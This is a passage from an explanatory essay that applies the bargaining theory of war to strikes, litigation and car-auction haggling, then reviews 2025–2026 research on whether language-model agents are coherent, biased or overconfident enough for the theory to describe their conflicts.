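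That fit is imperfect, though. The model predicts disputes in more than half of negotiations whenever there is any uncertainty, but the rate in utilities was only 43%. Cramton and Tracy suggest that a fixed cost of starting a dispute could explain the lower rates. To reproduce how quickly disputes settled, they also had to divide firms into 26 groups with different degrees of uncertainty.

### Can experience make strikes rarer?

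Melvin Reder and George Neumann proposed in 1980 that experienced pairs of bargainers develop rules that make strikes less likely. For example, a union and a firm might agree on when to begin talks or which other employers to use for wage comparisons. These rules take effort to develop, so the pairs with the most to lose from a strike should put the most effort into developing them. The theory therefore predicts fewer strikes where a strike would cost the two sides more in total.

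The evidence is divided. Pantsios and Polachek (2017) list four studies (including Reder and Neumann's own) that strongly support the theory, one that moderately supports it, and three that do not. The theory also has trouble explaining why strikes tend to be more common in booms, when they probably cost more because there is more output to lose.

Pantsios and Polachek argue that higher costs need not reduce strikes if they rise more for one side than for the other. The gamble on B's hidden cost of war shows how. Suppose there is a 35% chance that B's cost is high. If the high cost is 0.3, A does best by making the safe demand of 0.65, and there is no war. If the high cost is 0.35 instead, a high-cost B would concede 0.95. Demanding that much is now worth about 0.66 to A on average, slightly more than the safe demand. A therefore takes the gamble, and the chance of war rises from zero to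 65%, even though war has become more costly and both sides are as rational as before.

Experience might help in a different way, by correcting people's judgement. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews evidence that negotiations often fail because of a self-serving bias, in which each side's idea of a fair settlement leans in its own favor. In a laboratory wage dispute reported in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), pairs with larger biases had longer strikes.

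The most useful of these experiments for testing the bargaining theory removed private information about the case. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident. One played a plaintiff suing for $100,000 and the other played the defendant. They had 30 minutes to settle, and each paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed, the plaintiff received whatever a real judge had awarded after reading the same material, which was $30,560. The results counted towards the students' grades, and the students were also rewarded for guessing the judge's figure accurately.

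Before negotiating, students playing plaintiffs guessed an award about $22,000 higher on average than those playing defendants did, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. In other pairs, who first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the guesses differed by less than $5,000, only 4% failed to settle, and legal costs averaged $13,478 instead of $27,308. There were just 49 pairs, and some students may have guessed what the exercise was for, but the effect is large. The bargaining theory would predict this result, since people who have the same information and no bias should nearly always find a deal.

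However, the bias worked somewhat differently from what the simple theory suggests. In the pairs that failed to settle, the two sides' guesses differed by $41,800 on average. Going the full half hour without a deal cost a pair $60,000 in fees, so at the start the average failed pair had a range of settlements that both sides should have preferred to going to the judge. They probably lost that range by waiting. By the last five minutes they had already spent most of the fees, and a settlement would have saved the two of them only $10,000, too little to cover the difference between their guesses. A bias that leaves room for a deal at the start of a dispute can therefore still prevent one if the parties hold out while the fees add up.

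In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias did not help. They expected to see it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves. Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience helps much more, because a litigant who keeps getting disappointing verdicts can always blame the judges.

Field evidence supports them to some extent. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (1996), Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein studied teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which often cite comparable districts when they argue about pay. The unions picked districts with higher salaries than the boards did, and strikes were more common where the salaries in the two sides' chosen districts were further apart. These were real negotiators with jobs at stake. Some of them, though, may have chosen their comparisons as a bargaining tactic, without believing the districts were comparable.

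### Professionals who miss good deals

It is hard to know how often professionals miss deals that would benefit both sides, because sometimes no such deal exists. A dealer who refuses to sell a car for $6,000 may value it at more than any buyer would pay. In *The losses from failed negotiations*, the economist Bradley Larsen points out that nearly all academic studies of real negotiations avoid this difficulty by assuming that people always make a deal when one would benefit both sides.

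In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2020) tested that assumption on about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars at American wholesale auctions between 2007 and 2010. The buyers were car dealers, and the sellers were dealers or large institutions such as banks and rental companies. If the highest bid fell short of the seller's secret minimum price, the bidder and the seller could haggle by phone through the auction house.

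Larsen used the bids to estimate what the cars were worth to buyers, and the sellers' replies to the first offer to set limits on what the cars were worth to sellers. A seller who accepts $6,000 cannot value the car at more than that, and one who walks away from $6,000 cannot value it at much less. About 35% of the negotiations failed. Larsen estimates that 17–24% of all negotiations failed even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. These failures, along with the other costs of haggling, wasted 12–23% of what the two sides could have gained.

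Some of this waste is unavoidable. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either might value the good more, no voluntary way of bargaining can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values it more, at least not without a subsidy from an outsider. This is because both sides gain by misstating what the good is worth to them. Suppose a car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and $8,000 to the seller. One way to remove the incentive to lie is to charge the buyer whatever the seller says the car is worth, and pay the seller whatever the buyer says it is worth. Neither can then get a better price by lying. But the buyer pays $8,000 and the seller receives $10,000, so someone else has to provide the missing $2,000.

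But the theorem explains little of the loss Larsen found. The best possible procedure without a subsidy would have lost only about $9–59 per car compared with perfect trading. Actual bargaining lost a further $377–1,123 per car for cars from dealers and $223–834 for cars from institutions. Larsen suggests that the traders may have settled into a wasteful equilibrium, or that taking turns to make offers may be a poor way to bargain. The ideal procedure might also be too complicated for a real market, since it requires everyone to know how likely each possible valuation is.

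Private information is still part of the problem, because dealers who could see each other's valuations would have no reason to bluff. But most of the loss seems to depend on how they bargain, so better bargaining could avoid much of it. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang compare the auction-house employees who carry offers between the two sides. The best employees were 22% more likely to close a deal than the weakest, mainly by bringing the parties to agreement faster rather than by pushing those who disagreed to keep talking.

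Some of these findings should apply to any sophisticated bargainer, including a machine. A bargainer that carefully examined the weaknesses in its own position would avoid many of the failures in the lawsuit experiment, and two that agreed on a better procedure might recover much of what the car dealers lost. But skill does not remove the incentive to hide information, so some disputes would remain. A firm that gets better at judging what its union will accept may also get better at hiding its profits from the union.

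### Where the comparison with war breaks down

Wage disputes take place under laws that have no real equivalent between countries. American law generally forbids an employer to change the terms of work during a holdout until the talks reach an impasse, and it limits how far workers can slow down. A firm that locks its workers out may face a large liability if regulators find the lockout unfair, which may be one reason lockouts make up only about 3% of the stoppages in Cramton and Tracy's data. When two governments negotiate over territory, nobody can reliably stop one of them from moving troops during the talks.

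The stakes are also smaller in a strike than in a war. A union usually survives losing a strike, and the firm still needs workers. A state that loses a war may lose its army or its independence, and even a limited defeat can leave it too weak to resist the next demand.

Most importantly, a union and a firm can sign a contract that a court will enforce. The contracts in Cramton and Tracy's sample lasted 2.7 years on average, during which neither side had to rely on the other's goodwill. Strikes are therefore good evidence about private information and bias, but weak evidence about commitment problems, which Weisiger found behind the longest and most destructive wars.

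## Why might the theory fit AI agents better?

People who bargain for a living still misjudge their own prospects, and the leaders who choose wars often do not pay for them. These two faults explain much of the gap between the bargaining theory and what humans do. Software might have neither, which is the main reason to expect the theory to fit AI agents better. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

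1. The theory fits human conflicts imperfectly mainly because people are biased and because states and unions are not unitary actors.
2. Advanced AI agents will be less biased and less divided, and so closer to expected utility maximisers with accurate beliefs.
3. When such agents fight although both would have preferred a deal, the cause is nearly always private information, a commitment problem or a failure to coordinate.
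4. These causes will therefore explain more of the conflicts among AI agents than they do of human ones.

The conclusion is about why AI agents would fight, and it leaves open how often they would.

Premise 1 is mostly right, but Larsen's car dealers don't fit it well. Much of their waste seemed to come from how they took turns making offers, and AI agents could adopt a bad procedure as easily as people do.

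Clifton's essay on artificial general intelligence is the main source for premise 3. The case for premise 2 goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that capable agents will tend to become expected utility maximisers. But in the 2020 agenda, Clifton warned that this may not hold for AI systems with humans in the loop, or for agents that developers produce by artificial evolution without understanding how they work inside.

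### A short list of causes

Clifton treats advanced AI systems as expected utility maximisers and asks how two of them could end up with an outcome that both like less than some alternative. Clifton argues that the causes in premise 3 cover every case except a few implausible ones.

The reasoning starts with parties that have no secrets. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 2. Suppose instead that each side can make a conditional commitment, a binding policy whose action depends on what the other side has committed to. If both commit to "cooperate if the other has made this same commitment, and otherwise defect", each loses only 1. If one side backs out, the other defects and the side that backed out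 loses at least 2, so neither has a reason to back out.

Ehud Kalai and co-authors proved a general version of this in 2010. If two parties have no secrets, can make conditional commitments and can draw lots together, every efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can be reached in equilibrium. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would be better for both. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the parties must lack the power to commit, lack a way to draw lots for something they cannot divide, or have private information that one of them cannot or will not disclose.

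Even when a good equilibrium exists, the parties may fail to reach it. Suppose two hunters get 3 each if they hunt a stag together and 1 each if they both chase hares, while a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If each expects the other to chase a hare, both will do so, and neither can gain by switching alone. Similarly, the fully informed states in Slantchev's model keep fighting because giving in early might bring a terrible settlement.

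The parties may also fail to reach any equilibrium, as when two drivers each expect the other to swerve. In a more dangerous version, each side binds itself to a demand, and the two demands add up to more than the prize. The least likely case on Clifton's list is a party that refuses every deal because it suspects the other side would punish any willingness to cooperate.

Fearon's list excluded such failures because he assumed that the parties would settle on an efficient equilibrium whenever one existed. Clifton assumes only that each agent maximises expected utility given its beliefs.

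That weaker assumption makes the list less complete than it looks, because an agent can maximise expected utility and still have badly wrong beliefs. Two sides that are each certain of victory may both maximise expected utility by fighting, even if they have no secrets and could sign a binding treaty. Clifton rules this out only by assuming that the agents' beliefs are accurate apart from their private information. Premise 2 must therefore include unbiased beliefs as well as coherent preferences. The list also covers only conflict that harms both sides, and an agent that enjoyed its opponent's losses might prefer fighting to any deal.

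### Would rational agents fight at all?

Some people in online forums about AI have claimed that sufficiently rational agents would never fight. They argue that because war wastes resources, it happens only when two sides disagree about who would win, which means at least one side is wrong. In their view, agents that made no such mistakes would agree on the odds and divide the prize accordingly.

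Fearon's argument counters this claim in two cases. When A doesn't know B's cost of fighting, A's best demand can lead to war even if both sides agree on the odds of victory and A makes no mistake. A large enough advantage from striking first can also lead to war, even if neither side has any secrets.

Defenders of the claim usually reply that superintelligent agents would find ways to prove what they know and to bind themselves to their promises. Some count the power to commit as part of being sufficiently rational. These replies save the claim by making it about what the agents can do rather than how well they reason. An AI agent could reason flawlessly and, like Fearon's gunslingers, still have no way to make a rival believe its promises.

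### Do incoherent agents become coherent?

The usual argument for premise 2 is that agents with incoherent preferences give up things they value and get nothing in return. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to get its apple back. A trader can repeat this cycle, which philosophers call a money pump, until the agent has no money left.

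Circular preferences are also a problem for the bargaining theory. If an agent prefers war to one treaty, that treaty to a second, and the second to war, its bargaining range has no well-defined starting point.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if it maximised expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
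- Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that might yield X to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in its ranking, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when X is likely enough, and keep Y when Z is likely enough.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out and rejects an argument that AI agents will behave like expected utility maximisers. The argument assumes that breaking any of the conditions for expected utility maximisation exposes an agent to a money pump, and that developers and competition will weed out agents that lose money in this way.

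One problem is that continuity has no true money pump. An agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster and just as much to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. That is strange, but it does not guarantee a loss. An agent that felt this way about war might give up the whole prize to avoid the slightest chance of fighting.

The case for completeness is also in dispute. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The essay *There are no coherence theorems* replies with the example of someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg does not settle the choice, so the person has a gap in their preferences rather than being indifferent. They might swap the egg plus a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse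 than an option they have already turned down, a rule that never requires them to act against a preference. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works anyway if the aim is only to predict behaviour. A government could easily be unable to rank losing a province against losing 10,000 soldiers. Its cost of war would then not be a single number, and the limit of its bargaining range would be imprecise.

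Bales also doubts that avoiding every money pump is worth the effort. Suppose one company director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies in ruthless markets let their boards vote anyway, presumably because hardly anyone exploits these cycles. Lies, better information and force are easier ways to take advantage of others, and even perfectly coherent preferences do not protect against them. Coherence is also hard to achieve, because calculating expected utilities over a detailed picture of the world takes more computation than any machine could manage.

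Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that the threat of exploitation pushes AI systems towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations that they meet often or where somebody is likely to exploit them. This may be nearly enough for the bargaining theory, since a rival in a dispute has good reason to look for weaknesses. But training shapes behaviour most in the situations it includes, and a major crisis between powerful AI agents may resemble none of them.

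The AI researcher Rohin Shah also objects that the conclusion would be empty even if it were true, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that lies twitching on the ground maximises a function that gives a score of 1 to exactly those twitches. The bargaining theory needs more than a utility function, because it assumes that the agent counts war as bad for itself.

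Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the pressure acts on an agent's actual preferences, even if an observer could explain its behaviour with different ones. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by limiting the membership to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. This behaviour is consistent with some utility function, but if the assistant wants its user to have money, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to fix it, and more coherent assistants have an advantage over it. Grace does not know how strong these pressures are, and notes that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years under them.

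Bales's doubts about perfect coherence seem right, but the bargaining theory only requires agents to be roughly coherent. Experiments are needed to find out how close AI agents come to this.

### How consistent are the choices of language models?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and made it choose one. From these choices they estimated a utility for every outcome, allowing for some random variation from question to question.

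A single set of utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triplets formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as an expected utility maximiser would. The researchers then asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility just over 60% of the time.

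These results are the best support for premise 2, but they have weak points. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would have looked indifferent rather than inconsistent. They also found that larger models discount the future more like humans do, with a steep drop for short delays and a gentler one for long delays. An agent that discounts this way can change its mind just because time passes. It may sincerely plan to keep a treaty next year, then prefer the quick gain from breaking it when next year comes.

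Later experiments mostly confirm that models rank simple options consistently, but find that the strength of a preference is less stable. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models a choice between investments with different average returns and risks. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they nearly always rejected an investment that was worse in both respects. But reordering the list or adding a third option that was clearly worse could change how much a model valued an option. This changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent. In bargaining, though, a well-informed opponent will often make an offer that is only just acceptable, and can choose how to present it.

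Buchanan and Foster made the models answer immediately. Many newer systems are reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models met von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions more often when they reasoned first. Without reasoning, they often failed even basic requirements. But a reasoning model prompted to simulate mild fear turned down every gamble, however favourable. An agent in a dispute reads text that its opponent has written, so this sensitivity might matter more there than in a laboratory.

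A more basic objection is that a model may have several sets of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare 50 jokes, 50 possible victims of a runaway car, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. They used a stricter test than counting cycles. If a model has a single ranking with random noise, and it picks X over Y 80% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time, it should pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. Nearly every model broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the questions fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

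Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model resembles a parliament, in which different internally consistent rankings prevail on different occasions. If so, an AI agent might value the same province differently from one run to the next, and its opponent would face a private information problem that the agent itself could not resolve. But the evidence that these rankings are rival values is not strong. It took about three rankings to account for Qwen 2.5 14B's answers on which city was bigger, a question of fact. For Gemma 4 31B, one of the largest of the seven models studied, one ranking was enough for everything except jokes. Some of the variation may therefore be confusion that is less common in better models.

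Consistent answers may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, estimated utilities for seven newer models in the same way as Mazeika and colleagues, and these utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, since a plain instruction to try hard produced the better work 77% of the time.

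In the bargaining theory, a side that cares more about the prize will bear higher costs to get it. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested did not behave this way. But essay quality is an indirect measure of resolve. An AI agent deciding whether to accept an offer is choosing between outcomes, which is closer to the task on which the models were consistent.

Many AI agents will also bargain for someone else, so they need a coherent picture of what that person wants. If an agent thinks its user would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, it should also think that $20 would compensate the user for getting the second instead of the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested judgements of this kind and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. An agent could therefore have stable preferences of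 its own and still act on inconsistent judgements about its user's preferences.

### Random errors in long tasks

Choosing between two options takes a model one step, while a crisis may take hundreds. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined how models' consistency changes as tasks get longer. It divided their errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts.

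Suppose the best demand in a dispute is 0.65 of the prize. One agent always demands 0.75, and another demands 0.55 half the time and 0.75 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 0.01, but the first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first agent scores 0 and the second scores 1.

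They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Hard questions take longer, but that explains only part of the rise, because among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were much more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer on nearly every attempt at an open question about being disconnected.

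Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Among Qwen3 models, incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As the networks grew, their knowledge of where the target was improved faster than their ability to follow a steady path to it.

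This does less damage to premise 2 than it may seem to, because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount of variance. If a model's error falls from 0.010 to 0.004 while its incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, its variance still falls from 0.005 to 0.003. The rest of its error falls from 0.005 to 0.001, so the model is closer to the theory in both respects. The tasks also had right answers, so most of the results concern competence rather than a model's preferences. The commercial models tested date from 2025 and are much less capable than those of late 2026.

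The finding about long reasoning also seems to conflict with Tak and colleagues' finding that models became more rational when they reasoned. But when Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning is probably partly a symptom of incoherence, and less a cause of it.

If the finding does carry over to bargaining, AI agents would depart from the theory differently from human leaders. Hawkish biases push many leaders in the same direction, so they distort the overall pattern of wars. AI agents' random errors would partly cancel out over many disputes, so the theory might predict their average demands well, but the errors would still cause wars. If the opponent will concede at most 0.65 of the prize, an agent that demands 0.55 gets less than it could have, while one that demands 0.75 ends up at war.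 An agent that made each of these demands half the time would be right on average but would still fight in half of its disputes.

Averaging several attempts reduces this kind of error. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to the same question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. An AI agent could calculate its demand many times and send the average, but it could not do the same with an attack, because it cannot undo an attack and try again.

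## Do language models share the biases blamed for human wars?

Averaging many answers from a model removes random error, but not an error the model makes every time. Kahneman and Renshon listed seven such errors, or biases, that make human leaders too ready to fight. Language models learned to write from text by people with the same biases. If the models picked up those biases, AI agents would misjudge wars much as leaders do, and the bargaining theory would fit them no better than it fits humans.

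### Better beliefs, more human preferences

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models 16 classic questions from psychology, 100 times each. Ten questions tested beliefs, such as whether a model considers sample size, and six tested preferences about risk, uncertainty and delay. The researchers counted an answer as rational if it agreed with expected utility theory and the laws of probability, and as human-like if it repeated the mistake most people make.

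One preference question has two versions. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both versions offer a choice between a total of $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first version and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in every trial, while Llama 3 70B never did. An agent with this inconsistency might accept a treaty described as a gain but fight if the same treaty were described as a loss.

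Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. Gemini gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions, Claude to four, and GPT-4 and Llama to three each.

Bini and colleagues also compared each company's leading model with its predecessor and with a smaller model of the same generation. The leading models were 41 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to answer belief questions rationally, but 23 points less likely to answer preference questions rationally. Compared with the smaller models, they were 24 points more likely to answer rationally on beliefs and 33 points less likely on preferences. The preference results come from only six questions, so they could easily depend on which questions the researchers picked.

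Two financial tasks gave similar results. When models forecast the next value of a random series, the large ones were nearly right, while the small ones predicted too much persistence, as people do. But the large models made the same mistake when forecasting five steps ahead, which is closer to what a decision about war requires. In an investment task, visually striking features of a price chart, which also influence people, affected the large models more than the small ones.

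These errors were hard to correct. Telling the models to think like rational investors raised the share of rational answers by only three or four percentage points. Giving them a summary of the research on human mistakes and telling them to avoid those mistakes lowered that share by about 29 points on the questions the summary covered. The litigants in Babcock and colleagues' study did no better when told about their bias.

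The bargaining theory can accommodate mistaken beliefs much better than unstable preferences. If the trend Bini and colleagues found continued, models' beliefs would become more accurate, but their preferences would become less stable and so harder to reconcile with the theory.

### Do newer models follow the same pattern?

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024, so all three are now old. The newest comparable test, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), only partly supports the trend. It covers seven models, with five questions for each bias. Anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just mentioned, was in the same direction as in humans. The framing effect, which makes people's appetite for risk depend on whether a choice involves gains or losses, was in the opposite direction. Loss aversion, persistence with failing projects and confirmation bias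 also tended to be in the opposite direction in all seven models, but five questions each were too few to establish this firmly.

A model with a reversed framing effect is still inconsistent, but its bias is less likely to be hawkish. People gamble to escape a loss, while a model with the reverse bias would presumably become more cautious when facing a loss. Anchoring may be the more practical worry in a negotiation, since the opponent can choose the first number. It would probably reduce an agent's share more often than it would cause a war.

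Older but larger surveys also find plenty of bias. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, based on 2.8 million answers. Models with more than 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, showed less bias in 39.5% of cases. But some answers counted as biased are compatible with the bargaining theory. In one example, the model chooses between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The researchers treat taking the 100 as a bias because the gamble is worth 150 coins on average, but a perfectly consistent agent could take the 100 if it were risk-averse.

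*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a cleaner design, testing GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on each question with and without a possible trigger for bias. Triggers such as an irrelevant number or a past investment shifted the models' judgements by 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. Warnings reduced the models' habit of choosing whichever option came first, but made these errors of judgement slightly worse. Directly altering the models' internal activity worked better, cutting biased responses by 26–32%. Developers could do the same to an AI agent before a negotiation, but not to a human leader.

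In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models pictures unrelated to the investment they were considering. Cheerful pictures raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the models' estimates of whether the investment was good. This fits Bini and colleagues' finding that models can hold sound beliefs and still make unstable choices.

### Overconfidence

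The bargaining theory connects overconfidence about winning with war more directly than any other bias. In Bini and colleagues' questionnaire, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro never overestimated their own performance, which suggests that language models largely lack this bias. But tests on real tasks suggest that they are overconfident.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was too optimistic about its chances of completing a task. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a long task, and reasoning models did no better than others. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini agents that had just finished a set of tasks estimated their success rate at 77%, when it was 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work usually produced the most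 accurate estimates. Listing the weaknesses in their own case similarly helped the students in the lawsuit experiment.

The test closest to war is a debating contest. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten models and recorded each model's private estimate of its chance of winning after each of three speeches. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the first speech to 83.3% after the last, although the models had by then received their opponents' arguments. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were at least 75%. College debaters in an earlier study averaged 65%, with much more variation between individuals.

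The two debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to about 146% on average at the start and 167% at the end. If they had been fighting over a prize, a typical pair would have seen room for a deal only if war destroyed more than 46% of it at the start, or more than 67% by the end. When Prasad and Nguyen had models debate copies of themselves and told them that their chances were exactly even, the total rose only from 100% to 114%. With the combined costs of 0.25 in the earlier example, such a pair would still have found a deal.

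These models date from early 2025 and had nothing at stake, so the exact numbers may not carry over. But the rise during the debate is hard to reconcile with the view that fighting ends as experience brings the two sides' beliefs together.

More encouragingly for the theory, Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated estimates. Such an agent behaves like the theory's biased leader, who misjudges the odds but reasons correctly from them. The theory could predict the agent's behaviour if someone had measured its overconfidence beforehand.

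Training can also reduce overconfidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for confidence estimates that matched how its tasks turned out. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it remained as good at the tasks. This method needs many attempts with known outcomes. Developers could get them from simulated disputes, but an agent trained that way might still be overconfident in a real dispute unlike the simulated ones.

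### Hostile motives and rivals' offers

Human leaders tend to see a rival's motives as hostile. Recent models seem to have the opposite tendency, at least when judging someone who is not an opponent. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) describes a physician who discovers that a colleague is cheating an insurer. When the physician reported the fraud, four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, attributed the decision more to concern for others and less to a wish to harm the colleague than people did.

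To test whether models hide their suspicions, Wu and Shi trained simple classifiers to recognise each motive in the internal activity of an open model, Gemma 4 12B. They found little sign of suspected malice, so the model did not seem to be hiding it. However, the model rated good motives higher than its internal activity suggested.

This charity may disappear in a crisis. In a similar story about an employee who reports colleagues, 8.5–16.3% of people's explanations mentioned a wish to hurt or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a motive in 55–93% of its answers. Rival states usually have many grudges on record. If the charity did persist, it could lead an agent to underestimate a rival's malice and sign a deal that the rival intends to break.

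Knipper and colleagues' survey includes two related biases. The first is the tendency to blame behaviour on character. It was the only one of the eight biases that got worse when the prompt gave more detail, by up to 8.8%, which is a bad sign for agents that will read long intelligence briefings. The second is the tendency to read a meaning into an ambiguous event, such as people starting to laugh when someone walks into a room. The researchers counted both "good" and "bad" interpretations as biased, so the score doesn't show which kind a model favours.

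There seems to be no published test of whether language models undervalue an offer because an opponent made it. The nearest evidence comes from *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), which measured four models' agreement with 4,800 statements on political and social questions while varying the supposed author. All four agreed less when a statement was attributed to "a person from China". The effect was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, whose agreement with statements on international relations fell by about 24%. The model scored one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was given as "a person" and 0% when the author was given as Chinese, explaining that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle.

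This shows that a name can change a model's judgement of the same words, but agreeing with an opinion is different from valuing an offer. A test using offers would also have to rule out cases where the offer itself gives good reason for suspicion. In the gamble on B's hidden cost, a low-cost B would never concede more than 0.65 of the prize. If B offers 0.8, A learns that B's cost is high and may sensibly hold out for 0.9. Experimenters would therefore have to tell the model everything about the stakes, then present the same division as coming from the opponent, a mediator or the model's own side.

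### Sunk costs

A government that has lost many soldiers may continue a hopeless war so that they will not have died in vain. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. Questionnaires usually test for it in a single step. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), for example, the model reads about a past decision and evidence that it was wrong, and is then asked how willing it is to change course. The model shows the bias if it is less willing when the text says that it made the decision itself. But the model didn't make the decision and has lost nothing by it.

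*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) came closer to the real situation by having OpenAI's o4-mini make the first decision itself. Playing a financial executive, the model put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions. It then received five years of results for that division and divided another $20 million between the two. When its own choice had done badly, o4-mini gave that division $4.65 million on average, slightly less than the $5.18 million it gave when a predecessor had made the bad choice. People in the original experiment instead gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

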